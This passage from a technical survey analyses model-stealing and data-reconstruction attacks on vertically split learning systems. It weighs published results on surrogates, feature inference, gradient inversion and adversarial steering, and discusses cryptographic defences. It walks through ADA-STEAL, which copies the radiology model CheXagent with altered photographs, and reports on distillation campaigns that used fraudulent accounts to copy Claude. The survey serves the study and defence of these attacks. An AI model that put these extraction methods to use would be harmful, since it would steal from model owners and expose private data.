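3. It submits these cases honestly and records the predicted classes, which also improve the next round of clustering.
4. When additional cases hardly make the selection more representative, it stops and trains the surrogate on the recorded classes.

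The client uses the joint model's answers in place of the true labels that model completion requires, so it needs no help from anyone else. With test sets of 10,000 cases, the client stopped after submitting about 1,000.

In a preliminary test with randomly chosen cases, the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.22% after the client had submitted a tenth of the test images and 86.24% after it had submitted all of them. On a table made from Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rose only from 78.07% to 78.44%. Accuracy may have plateaued because the surrogate had already extracted all it could from the client's own features, or because the bottom model was so well trained that the new classifier had little left to learn.

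Tan and colleagues don't report separately how often the surrogate agrees with the joint model. In another of their tests, which used slightly compressed embeddings, the joint models reached 92.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 90.67% on the tabular data. If those accuracies also hold for the models in the preliminary test, the CIFAR-10 surrogate disagreed with its target on between 6% and 21% of the images.

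None of the paper's seven datasets combines modalities, although the paper calls them "multimodal". Three consist of photographs, two of texts and two of tables, and the tables are greyscale pictures with their pixels written out in a row. Each party gets a piece of the same picture, text or table. Two halves of a photograph usually show the same object, so they probably share much more information than a scan and an insurance record do.

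Tan and colleagues also varied the client's share of the features from 90% to 10% on the two tables. The surrogate's accuracy fell gradually as the share shrank, and also fell when they divided the features among up to ten parties. This experiment comes closest to varying the exposure, but they assigned the features at random. A client with a tenth of the pixels still had about 78 points scattered over the whole picture. Each loss of features therefore made the picture a little coarser, whereas losing a modality can remove a whole kind of information at once.

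The client used the surrogate to steer the joint prediction. It altered its inputs until the surrogate gave the class it wanted, while trying to avoid the server's detector for unusual embeddings. On CIFAR-10, about 89% of the images then got the chosen class, compared with 9% when the client behaved honestly. This success rate is a poor measure of the quality of the copy. In a simpler variant, the client just resubmitted inputs that had received the desired class earlier, which worked in 36% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset and network.

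There is some evidence from another field that an attacker can copy a model while seeing only part of its inputs. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) examines models pretrained on networks of connected items, each with a list of attributes. An attacker who could see the attributes of only a few items made up the rest, used them to query the target and still obtained a good copy. But that target accepted invented attributes, whereas the hospital can't submit an invented insurance record because the record has to come from the insurer.

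### Recovering what the other party holds

The hospital might get around this restriction if it could infer the records it never received. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied how much a party can infer about its partner's features from its own features and the joint model's predictions, in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*. Their attacker is the active party and has the complete trained model, including the weights for its partner's features.

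In their example, a bank knows that a customer is 25 and has an income of 2,000. A financial technology company knows the customer's deposits D and how often they shop online, S. A logistic regression with three classes returns the probabilities 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. From these, the bank can work out the differences between the logits. After subtracting the contributions of age and income, it is left with two equations:

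0.0003·D + 0.01·S = 2.434

−0.0002·D + 0.03·S = −1.511

The solution is D = 8,012 and S = 3.05, which differs slightly from the true values of 8,000 and 3 because of rounding. This is the equation-solving attack on prediction services in reverse, because the bank knows the weights and solves for the inputs. A model with c classes gives c − 1 equations, so the bank can recover up to c − 1 unknown features exactly.

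Neural networks don't give such simple equations. For these, Luo and colleagues train a generator G, which receives the attacker's own features a and some random numbers r and guesses the missing features. The attacker feeds a and the guess into the joint model f and compares the result with the prediction v that it observed for that case. Training minimises the sum of

ℓ(f(a, G(a, r)), v)

over all recorded predictions, plus a penalty if the guesses vary too much.

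They tested the attack on four data tables about bank customers, credit cards, motor faults and news articles. In one test, 40% of the bank-customer features were missing and the joint model was a logistic regression. With all features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the average squared errors were:

| Version of the attack | Error |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.1216 |
| Without the penalty on variation | 0.1474 |
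| Without random numbers | 0.1514 |
| Without the attacker's own features | 0.1705 |
| Without the generator | 0.2862 |
| Random guessing | 0.2459 |

The complete attack halves the error of random guessing, but random guessing is a weak baseline. If a guess u at a value x has mean 0.5, its expected squared error is (x − 0.5)² plus the variance of u. Luo and colleagues drew their guesses from two distributions, with variances of 0.083 and 0.063. Always guessing 0.5 would remove this variance and give an error of about 0.16 or 0.18. The attack without the attacker's own features is therefore about as good as always guessing 0.5, and the complete attack has an error a quarter to a third lower.

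This suggests that the attacker learns mostly from the correlation between its own features and the missing ones. Consistent with this, features closely related to the attacker's own were easier to recover, and the error rose as the share of missing features grew. Rounding the probabilities to one decimal ruined the equation-solving attack but hardly affected the generator. The generator did better against neural networks than against logistic regression, and it improved with more recorded predictions. It beat random guessing in every test, even with 60% of the features missing.

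Training the generator also trains a surrogate. Once trained, G needs only the attacker's own features, a, and random numbers, r, so f(a, G(a, r)) can imitate the joint model's predictions without the other features. Its fidelity can't exceed the highest possible with the attacker's features. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how well this surrogate predicts, and they attacked the same cases they had used to train the generator, so their errors don't show how it would perform on new customers.

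The attack doesn't steal f either, since the attacker must already have it. Luo and colleagues call the method black-box because it works with any differentiable model, but the attacker has to pass gradients through that model. *UIFV* (2024), which presents another reconstruction attack, objects that passive parties usually don't share their models. In the running example, the institute has the top model but not h2, so it couldn't train this generator to guess records. It could train one to guess the insurer's embeddings, but the insurer already sends it those of all joint patients.

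The reverse direction, from client to server, is closer to the hospital's position. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Data from Active Party in Vertical Split Learning*, present PASTA, an attack by a passive party that has no access to the active party's features or embeddings. It works in these steps:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs them, makes a rough guess at the missing part from correlations between features.
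2. The client builds a shadow model of the whole system and trains it to return gradients like those it receives from the server.
3. A second network refines the guess, guided by these gradients.

PASTA reached a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.51 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. An SSIM of 1 means two images are identical. Most details remained visible even when the client had no outside images from the same source.

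The shadow model resembles the surrogate in gradient matching, and its use suggests that gradients can reveal something about a partner's data as well as the server's layers. But the scores measure the quality of the recovered images, not how well the shadow model would replace the real one. The data were also all images. A client with half of a face can guess much about the other half before it receives any gradients, while the hospital can infer much less about an insurance claim from a chest scan.

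### One modality against several, in other attacks

Researchers have compared one modality with several in attacks that recover or identify training data. *MMGIA* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies gradient inversion, in which a server tries to reconstruct a client's data from the gradients of the client's model. In its horizontal setting, every client has both images and texts and sends the server separate gradients for an image network and a text network.

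The attack first reconstructs the image and the text separately, by searching for inputs that would produce the observed gradients. It then uses CLIP to turn both reconstructions into embeddings in a common space. If z_image and z_text are these embeddings, their weighted average is

z = w_image·z_image + w_text·z_text.

The reconstruction whose gradients better match the observed ones gets the larger weight. The attack moves both reconstructions towards z, then resumes matching gradients, and repeats these steps until the two embeddings are similar enough.

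The table below compares this with the best attack on a single modality. The image scores are SSIM, and the text scores are ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the reconstruction shares with the original, on a scale up to 100.

| Dataset | Image, one modality | Image, both | Text, one modality | Text, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.876 | 0.927 | 62.4 | 79.8 |
| OpenI (chest X-rays and reports) | 0.379 | 0.479 | 44.1 | 51.6 |
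| Flickr30K (photographs and captions) | 0.446 | 0.517 | 51.9 | 60.7 |

Using both modalities helps in every row. The X-rays with reports come close to real medical data, but the CIFAR-100 texts are artificial, since each one only names the class of the image in a fixed sentence. Zheng and colleagues used 100 images from each dataset, and these results come from gradients of one case at a time. With four X-rays in a batch, the quality of the reconstructed images fell by about half.

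The comparison also changes two things at once, because the combined attack adds both a second modality and CLIP, which has already been trained extensively to match images with texts. When Zheng and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained further on radiology, the X-ray score rose from 0.479 to 0.652. This increase is larger than the gain from adding the text, although both tests used the same kind of gradients.

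A second modality also does not always help. A simpler version of the attack pulls the two embeddings directly towards each other, and the worse reconstruction can then degrade the better one. On Flickr30K with a small text network, this version scored 46.2 for text, less than the 49.7 of an attack on text alone. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) had concluded earlier in *MGIA* that attacks on several modalities reveal more than attacks on one. But MGIS, a related attack by two of the same researchers, scored 0.264 on the X-rays in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, below the 0.379 of the best image-only attack.

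Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a particular case was in the training data. In *The Hidden Risk*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on multimodal federated learning with three datasets. They found multimodal models more vulnerable because the modalities contribute unequally. Attacking only the dominant modality was about as accurate as attacking the whole model and took less computation. They got the best results by choosing which modality to attack for each case, because different modalities reveal different members of the training data.

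This fits the estimates for MIMIC, where one modality held nearly all the useful information. It also suggests that which modality an attacker has can matter more than how many. But Luo and colleagues point out that membership is not secret in vertical federated learning, since every party knows which cases are included.

*Lost in Modality* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2025) tested membership inference attacks on two families of large models that accept images and text, once with both inputs and once with text alone. When the test data resembled the training data, both versions worked about equally well, with a slight advantage for images and text together. With data from elsewhere, adding images made the attack worse because they hid the signs of membership.

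In *Enhancing Privacy in Multimodal Federated Learning with Information Theory*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) use conditional mutual information to estimate how much each modality leaks, and adjust its protection accordingly, since some modalities leak more than others. They also reduce the leakage from one modality to another, because modalities are correlated. For example, if a scan and a radiologist's report both reveal a broken rib, hiding the scan perfectly wouldn't keep the fracture secret. The same kind of measure gives the limits on copying a joint model from one modality, but Xiao and colleagues apply it to private data.

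### Why a data leak is not a copied model

Zheng and colleagues study a horizontal setting, where the attacker already has the model and lacks only the data. In vertical federated learning, an attacker could have every training record and still not know the weights. If it also had the outcomes, it could train its own model and perhaps match the joint model's accuracy, but the two models would not necessarily make the same mistakes.

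Correlation between modalities also affects data theft and model theft differently. If the hospital could calculate the insurance record exactly from the scan, it could recover every record, but the records would add nothing to a copied model that already uses the scans. If the record were unrelated to the scan, the hospital couldn't use the scan to guess it, and a copy based on scans alone would lack everything the record contributes. Evidence that correlated modalities make data easier to reconstruct therefore doesn't show that a model thief gains much from having several of them.

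A data leak could still be one step in stealing a model. If the institute reconstructed the hospital's scans from their embeddings, it could use the pairs of scans and embeddings to train a surrogate of h1. The surrogate's quality would depend on whether the reconstructions kept the details that h1 uses, which an SSIM score doesn't measure. For example, a reconstructed X-ray could look almost right but lack the small shadow that decides the prediction.

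### Copying a medical model with ordinary photographs

An attacker can also copy a model without any of its training data. Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, copied CheXagent, a model with several billion parameters that writes radiology reports on chest X-rays. Their attacker used only the small photographs in CIFAR-100 and had no X-rays or medical expertise.

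When CheXagent receives a picture of a mushroom, it still writes a report, but usually a short and repetitive one that mentions no disease. A copy trained on such reports would learn little about illness. The attack, ADA-STEAL, therefore looks for pictures that provoke more varied reports:

1. The attacker sends 500 photographs to CheXagent and trains its own model on the reports that come back.
2. A freely available language model writes a varied set of findings, most of them abnormal, without seeing any image.
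3. The attacker alters each photograph slightly so that its own model becomes more likely to write those findings. It sends the altered photographs to CheXagent and trains on the new reports.

Repeating the steps brought the total to 1,500 queries. The attacker never trained on the invented findings themselves, only on CheXagent's replies.

Shen and colleagues started from two models. One was Idefics, a general model for images and text. The other was CheXagent with its medically trained language model replaced by the general one from which it had been developed. The table gives the RadGraph score, which checks the findings in a report, and the relations between them, against a radiologist's report:

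| Starting model | Test set | Before the attack | Knockoff Nets | ADA-STEAL | CheXagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics | MIMIC-CXR | 0.7 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 20.7 |
| Idefics | IU X-ray | 0.3 | 14.0 | 19.4 | 26.1 |
| Altered CheXagent | MIMIC-CXR | 0.6 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 20.7 |
| Altered CheXagent | IU X-ray | 0.5 | 22.0 | 25.8 | 26.1 |

The copies reached 74% to 99% of the target's score. Copies made with unaltered photographs, listed under Knockoff Nets, already reached 54% to 84%, although Shen and colleagues write that existing attacks are not effective against such models. These percentages compare the copy's quality with the target's. They don't measure how often the copy wrote the same findings as CheXagent about the same X-ray, so they are closer to accuracy than to fidelity.

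The altered CheXagent did better than Idefics on this score, but not on every measure of wording. Only its language model had been replaced, so it apparently kept the original's way of processing X-rays. If so, this attacker resembled a client that holds a trained bottom model and copies the rest, and the comparison is another sign of how much an inherited part can help. The two starting models also differ in other ways, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

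A further test suggests that photographs may work better than real X-rays as the attacker's starting images. The Idefics copy scored 14.1 on MIMIC-CXR when the attacker started with photographs, but only 7.9 with X-rays from the target's own training data. Shen and colleagues had expected the X-rays to give the highest score. They attribute the result to the alterations, which made the X-rays look less like real ones. The test doesn't include unaltered X-rays, which a real attacker would presumably try first. Images of random noise didn't work at all.

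ADA-STEAL is multimodal in that CheXagent reads an image and writes text. The instruction was the same for every image, so the attacker varied only the image, which it could choose freely. The hospital has less freedom, because the insurer would add a patient's real record even if the hospital submitted an unrelated photograph under that patient's number.

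## What can be done with an approximate copy, and has it happened in practice?

How close a copy must be to the original depends on its use. The copies of CheXagent wrote worse reports than the original, but a clinic without access to the original might still want a copy. Someone who wants to predict without a partner needs accuracy, though a few extra mistakes may cost less than the partner's fee. A rough copy can be enough for someone who wants to mislead the joint model or work back from an embedding to private data, because they mainly need to know how the original's output changes with its input.

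### Predicting without the partner

A server that has copied a client's bottom model can use the copy in place of the client's model. In the undefended tests in *Model Rake*, the joint model had an accuracy of 79.46% on Covertype with a five-layer copy and 80.41% with the original. The two versions agreed on 98.69% of cases. But the copy still needs inputs, so if the institute dropped the hospital, it could use its copy of h1 only for patients whose scans it could get elsewhere.

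A client that leaves, by contrast, keeps its own inputs but loses its partners'. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the completed models scored 3 to 32 points below the joint models on new cases.

A party can also stay in the partnership and use a copy to pay less. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*, describe the usual arrangement as "pay-as-you-go". For example, a bank that checks card payments for fraud asks a payment service to process its own data on the same customers, and pays according to the number of cases. They don't study copying as a way to avoid the fee, but a simple calculation shows when it would be worthwhile. If doing without the partner lowers accuracy by d and an average mistake costs M, the bank saves money whenever

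fee per case > d × M.

Suppose accuracy falls from 97% to 95% and each mistake costs $10. The extra mistakes then cost an average of 20 cents per payment, so the bank saves money if the service charges more than that to check each payment. The bank could also use its own model for the clear cases and pay the service only for the doubtful ones. If one payment in ten is doubtful, the bill falls by 90%.

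To do this, the bank needs a surrogate that predicts the joint model's answer from the bank's own features, and there is a limit to how closely such a surrogate can match the joint model. Copying the payment service's bottom model wouldn't work, because the bank would still lack the service's data on each customer. The bank also has the true labels for past payments, so the joint model's recorded answers may not add much.

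### Why a rough copy can mislead the original

A client can also use a copy to prepare inputs that make the joint model give a wrong answer. With c = 0, the linear top model from the earlier example is z = 2·a1 − a2. If the client's copy has weights of 1 and −1 instead of 2 and −1, and the embeddings are spread evenly in all directions, the copy and the original disagree on about 10% of patients.

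The client wants to raise the logit by moving the embedding a distance of 1. Moving it in the best direction, (2, −1), raises the logit by 2.24. Moving it in the copy's direction, (1, −1), raises the logit by 2.12, which is 95% as much. Even a copy with weights of 1 and 1, which agrees with the original on only 60% of patients, gives a direction that raises the logit. The client would have to move the embedding about three times as far for the same effect, and a larger change is easier to detect.

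Three recent studies test this kind of attack in vertical federated learning. In all three, the attacker is a client that follows the protocol during training and has its own data, its trained bottom model and the gradients it received. It doesn't know the top model's design or weights, and it can't query the server, unlike the client in *VTarbel*, which collected the server's predicted classes. The studies differ mainly in where the attacker gets labels.

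*Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) presents PGAC, an attack on image classifiers. The attacking client has labelled images from a different source than the joint model's training data, such as shop photographs instead of webcam pictures. It trains a surrogate of the top model on these images, then adapts the surrogate to its own unlabelled data, partly by making the surrogate's gradients resemble those received from the server. The client then uses the surrogate to alter its inputs so that the joint model gives the answer the client chose, whatever the other parties send.

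*Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Graph-based Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to graphs, which are networks of items such as products or scientific papers. Each party knows some of the items' attributes and some of the links between them. In the paper's attack, SGAC, the attacker alters its embeddings instead of its raw data.

The next table shows how often the surrogate agreed with the joint model and how often the attack produced the chosen answer. For the last column, the researchers gave the attacker real labelled training data and the other parties' real test data:

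| Attack and data | Classes | Surrogate's fidelity | Attack success | Success with real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGAC, office objects | 10 | 91.84% | 95.60% | 99.85% |
| PGAC, ImageNet and Caltech photographs | 84 | 87.81% | 93.83% | 97.73% |
| PGAC, DomainNet (photographs, paintings, drawings) | 40 | 83.78% | 89.44% | 92.85% |
| SGAC, online shopping | 10 | 78.63% | 85.60% | 97.83% |
| SGAC, computer-science papers | 25 | 73.17% | 80.83% | 91.74% |
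| SGAC, academic publications by country | 10 | 75.46% | 83.55% | 94.57% |

In every row, the attack's success rate was higher than the surrogate's fidelity, which is how often it agreed with the joint model. Fidelity is also measured on ordinary inputs close to the decision boundary, where a small error in the surrogate changes the answer. An attacker can push its input well past the boundary, so these errors matter less to the attack.

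An attack's success depends on more than the quality of the copy. In PGAC, the attacker also generates varied inputs for the other party and prepares its own input to prevail against them. Without this step, the attack succeeded in 83.77% of cases instead of 95.60%, even though it used the same surrogate, with a fidelity of 91.84%. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues removed all three main components of SGAC, fidelity dropped to 30.48%, but the attack still succeeded in 40.67% of cases.

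Both attacks make strong assumptions about the attacker's outside data. The data must include the class the attacker wants to produce, and PGAC also needs complete images, because the attacker uses them to imitate the other party's half. The hospital would therefore need scans, insurance records and outcomes for the same patients from another source. With 100 such cases per class, it would have more data than many attackers had in the earlier experiments.

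The data in the PGAC tests also make the attack look easier than it would be for the hospital. The two parties hold halves of the same images, and *Model Rake* notes that separate organisations rarely share images like this. In one test with the server and 32 other clients, the attacker had only 1.51% of the features, but its surrogate still agreed with the joint model on 82.12% of the images, and the attack succeeded in 85.18% of cases. Such a small part of an image can predict the joint model's answer this well only if the parts are highly redundant. A scan is unlikely to reveal nearly as much about an insurance record.

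One motive for these attacks is money. If partners share rewards according to how much each influences the predictions, a client that makes the others' data irrelevant could claim most of the reward. Both papers mention this motive, but they measure how often the attacker gets its chosen answer, not how much it would earn.

### Spoiling the answers without being noticed

VeFIT, an attack by Huang and colleagues, has the more modest aim of making the joint model give a wrong answer, no matter which one. Huang and colleagues assume that the client, called the "data party", has worked out the labels of 10% of the training cases from the gradients, as in earlier label inference attacks. The client trains a small classifier on top of its own bottom model, much as in model completion, and uses this surrogate to find one alteration that it can apply to every case. According to the paper, the surrogate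 only has to capture "a coarse decision boundary".

When the client altered every case, the results were:

| Data | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.97% | 54.22% |
| Credit-card fraud | 97.97% | 48.64% |
| Medical images | 97.26% | 61.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.99% | 34.67% |

The average loss is 34.49 percentage points. A client could also ruin the predictions by sending random numbers, so the loss alone doesn't show how much the surrogate helps. The surrogate lets the client do damage while keeping its embeddings close to the honest ones. When half of the cases were altered, three existing detectors found only 29% of the altered cases on average, and just over half of their alarms were correct.

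Huang and colleagues propose random audits, in which protected hardware on the client's machine recomputes some of the embeddings and the server compares them with those it received. They report a 99.99% probability of exposing a client that alters more than 5.4% of cases. If the audit checks n random cases and the client has altered a share K of all cases, the chance of missing every altered case is (1 − K)ⁿ. For K = 5.4%, 166 checks bring this chance below 0.01%. This kind of audit would catch a client that uses its copy to tamper with predictions, but not one that only makes the copy.

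### From a stolen bottom model to private data

*Model Rake* describes a two-step attack in which the server copies a client's bottom model by regression, then uses the copy to recover the client's data. The second step means training a generator that turns random numbers into artificial records. The server passes these records through the copied model and adjusts the generator until the resulting embeddings match those of the client's real records.

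The copy is useful here because the server can't run the client's own model on its guesses. An imperfect copy can still work, but its errors carry over to the reconstruction. Even a perfect copy wouldn't always identify the right record, since different records can have nearly the same embedding.

The researchers tested the attack on two tables, with numerical values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Without a defence, the average squared error was 0.027 on Covertype and 0.065 on a table of rice grains. For the rice table, that is a typical error of about a quarter of the range, so the reconstructed values are only roughly right.

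The lower error on Covertype isn't clearly a better result. Forty of its 54 columns represent soil types, and in each row exactly one of them is 1 and the rest are 0. Guessing 0 for all forty, without looking at any embedding, gives an average squared error of 1/40, or 0.025, on those columns. The paper doesn't compare the attack with this kind of guess, so it's hard to tell how much private information the server recovered.

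The same problem affects the paper's claim that its defence raises the error about 580-fold, to 15.87. When the values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who always guesses 0.5 can't have an error above 0.25. The defence may well have made the generator useless, but an attacker would discard its absurd outputs and could still guess from the averages.

### Reported copying of commercial models

All of these attacks on divided models took place in experiments. None of the studies reports a theft from a working partnership, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Wu and colleagues say that few such systems are in real use. A client that trains a surrogate on gradients it was supposed to receive also creates no unusual traffic, and a company that discovered a theft might settle privately.

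With commercial language models, by contrast, developers and governments have made detailed public accusations of distillation without the owner's consent. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
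|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of tools |

That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, which might not stand out if each account were examined separately. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their repetitive prompts and by technical data that linked the accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports export controls against China. It described the evidence in its statement but did not publish the records.

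None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable to build its model Kimi K3.

A joint advisory issued in September by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models copied. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, probably pursued with the Chinese government's knowledge.

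The advisory says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so either the dates or the list of models is wrong. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly who copied which models, though it doesn't refute the general accusation.

China's public replies have mostly concerned American restrictions. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported in September that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. In June, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about a US trade blacklist that was supposed to include DeepSeek. According to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the Chinese state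 newspaper Global Times, the spokesperson Lin Jian accused the US of overstretching the concept of national security, but his answer was about the blacklist, not copying.

In October, members of both US parties proposed a bill that would have the government develop guidance against distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). On 20 November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing those responsible. It also found that American firms help supply the data.

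Some evidence suggests that the copied outputs were valuable. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next large model. Z.AI did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

### How far the comparison goes

These reports make it plausible that companies will copy a valuable model when they can, but they don't show how likely a client in distributed learning is to succeed. A customer of a language model writes the whole input and can ask about anything, as often as its accounts allow. A client supplies only its own share of the input, and only for cases that the partners have in common.

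A language model's reply can also reveal much more than a yes-or-no prediction, which gives away at most one bit. It can run to hundreds of words and include the steps of an argument. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. The accused companies apparently wanted to improve particular skills in their own models, so they didn't need a surrogate that agrees with Claude on every question. The published figures count exchanges and accounts, but don't measure the fidelity of any copy or how much the copied outputs improved the companies' models.

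In other respects a training partner is better placed than a customer. It has a bottom model shaped by the joint training, it receives gradients, and it owns part of the training data. It doesn't need thousands of false accounts to get any of this. But the other partners know who it is and usually have a contract with it, so it risks more if they catch it.

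## Which defences stop the copying without spoiling the joint model?

Most of the defences so far make a party's messages or trained part less informative. Noise, pruning and the L1 penalty reduce accuracy a lot for the protection they give. A later attack largely defeats Model Rake, and moving the cut layer or spreading out the embeddings mainly hinders model completion. The partners can also withhold something altogether, such as the messages, the trained parts or the predictions. If a thief still makes a copy, the partners can try to prove where it came from.

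### Calculating with numbers nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. If the hospital encrypts a 3 and the insurer encrypts a 5, the server can add them to get an encrypted 8, which only the holder of the secret key can read. Yu and colleagues note that most systems use partially homomorphic schemes, which allow only some operations. Fully homomorphic schemes allow any calculation but are much slower.

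Secret sharing splits a number into pieces that look random. Two servers that count modulo 100 could store 42 as 77 and 65, because 77 + 65 = 142, and 142 − 100 = 42. Neither piece reveals anything on its own. To add two secrets, each server adds its own pieces, but multiplication takes more work. To multiply a and b, the servers use shared random numbers x and y whose product they have also shared in advance. They reveal only a − x and b − y, then use the identity

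ab = (a − x)(b − y) + (a − x)·y + (b − y)·x + xy.

Neural networks also need comparisons and exponentials, which take many more messages. *Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series* (Fenaux, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that activation functions can account for 93% of the running time in systems that calculate this way, known as secure multi-party computation.

Trusted hardware processes data in a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner can't see into. It avoids most of this extra calculation, but the partners have to trust the chip. Zhao and colleagues mention attacks that use electromagnetic emissions or the timing of a processor's memory against models in edge computing and federated learning.

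### Three levels of secrecy

Yu and colleagues sort cryptographic defences by what a party can still read during training. The last two columns below apply their scheme to surrogate attacks:

| Level | What a party can read | Copying it blocks | Copying it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-1, hidden messages | Its own part and that part's updates | Regression on embeddings | Gradient matching |
| S-2, only the finished part | Its own part after training | Gradient matching | Model completion |
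| S-3, nothing but predictions | No model part, not even its own | Model completion | Training on predictions |

At S-1, the institute can no longer read the hospital's embeddings, so it can't fit a surrogate of h1 to them. The hospital still receives the gradients for its own weights, usually summed over a batch of patients. It can often recover each patient's 64 gradient numbers from these sums, because it knows how each weight affects each patient's embedding and so gets one linear equation per weight. If the last layer of h1 has 200 inputs and 64 outputs, its weights give 12,800 equations. A batch of 100 patients has only 6,400 unknown gradient numbers, so the hospital can normally solve for them all. With more than 200 patients, this layer alone wouldn't give enough equations.

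*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equations to help honest clients train. The servers add noise to the summed gradients, and each client then estimates the gradients for individual cases. Without the noise, a client could solve the equations exactly and use the results for gradient matching. Yu and colleagues also cite attacks that infer the labels from gradients in encrypted systems.

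At S-2, the hospital receives no gradients it can read, but it gets h1 unencrypted at the end. Yu and colleagues point out that this leaves model completion possible. The institute still has its top model, so it can run PCAT, an attack that uses the top model as a teacher for new bottom models.

S-3 prevents both, because the hospital can't run h1 alone and the institute can't read g. The parties must keep the models encrypted during use too, or run them in trusted hardware, which adds overhead for every new patient. Someone must still receive the predictions, and that party can train a surrogate on them. The attacker's own modalities limit how faithful the surrogate can be, but encryption doesn't lower that limit.

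Yu and colleagues list six systems for neural networks that rely mainly on homomorphic encryption, and five of them reach only S-1. The designers mostly wanted to protect data, and hiding the messages already helps a great deal with that.

### What it costs for a neural network

In *Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series*, the clients are banks that each hold some of the same person's card transactions. Running the entire model under multi-party computation would have taken 157 days for a run of predictions with the largest version, which has 86 million parameters. Letting the clients run their bottom models normally and protecting only the top model reduces this overhead, but a batch of 64 cases still required 1.7 gigabytes of messages.

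Fenaux and colleagues therefore split the top model again. A large public part processes readable embeddings, a small private part processes secret-shared ones, and a final layer combines the results. This took 8.6 seconds and 19 megabytes per batch, but accuracy was 10.21% lower than with the entire model protected.

The public part, whose embeddings are readable, is a weak spot for a model owner. To protect these embeddings, the clients train them until a second network, the discriminator, can't tell which client sent them. This may hide facts about the data, but it doesn't hide how a bottom model turns inputs into embeddings, so a server with suitable inputs could still copy the model by regression. The protection would also be harder to achieve with several modalities. The clients in the experiments had random portions of the same kind of sequence, so their embeddings could easily look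 alike. Embeddings of scans and insurance records would have to lose much of what distinguishes them to look alike.

Khan, Budzys and Michalas (2025), in *Split Happens*, protect the middle of a U-shaped network. Two servers run it on masked inputs using function secret sharing, in which each server holds only a share of the function it computes. Ten epochs of training on a small network gave these results:

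| Dataset | Training time, unprotected | Training time, protected | Accuracy, unprotected | Accuracy, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.44 minutes | 171 minutes | 99.30% | 97.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.20 minutes | 570 minutes | 65.79% | 45.78% |

The 20-point loss on CIFAR-10 is probably not inherent to secret sharing. An older system that protected the whole network in a similar way kept 65.57% accuracy, but took 2,234 minutes.

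Khan and colleagues argue that their method stops PCAT because the servers never see the client's embeddings, but PCAT doesn't need them. The method should still stop PCAT because neither server holds readable weights, so neither has a usable teacher. This protection disappears if the two servers cooperate. Khan and colleagues also don't consider a dishonest client, who might want to copy the middle layers.

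Some published figures for the time encryption adds are much lower. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025), encrypting the embeddings of tissue images added 0.73 seconds, or about 6.5%, to each training epoch. This figure covers only the clients' encryption time, spread over 30 epochs. It leaves out the server's calculations on the encrypted numbers, and the data weren't vertically divided.

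The system by Jin and colleagues strongly protects the data but not the model. Three servers train a top model on secret shares, while two clients run ordinary ResNet-18 networks, which limits the heavy computation to a single layer. The system tolerates at most one dishonest server. The servers add enough noise for differential privacy and then publish the top model, so the system would not suit a research institute that wants to keep that model secret.

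### Parts that stop fitting together

Another approach leaves the calculations readable but makes the weights useless to a thief who collects them piece by piece. Unextractable Protocol Models, by Long and colleagues, uses random matrices for this purpose in networks whose layers are spread over many participants.

Suppose one participant multiplies its internal values a by a matrix V and sends the result to the next, who multiplies it by U. They pick a random invertible matrix T and replace

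V with V·T, and U with T⁻¹·U.

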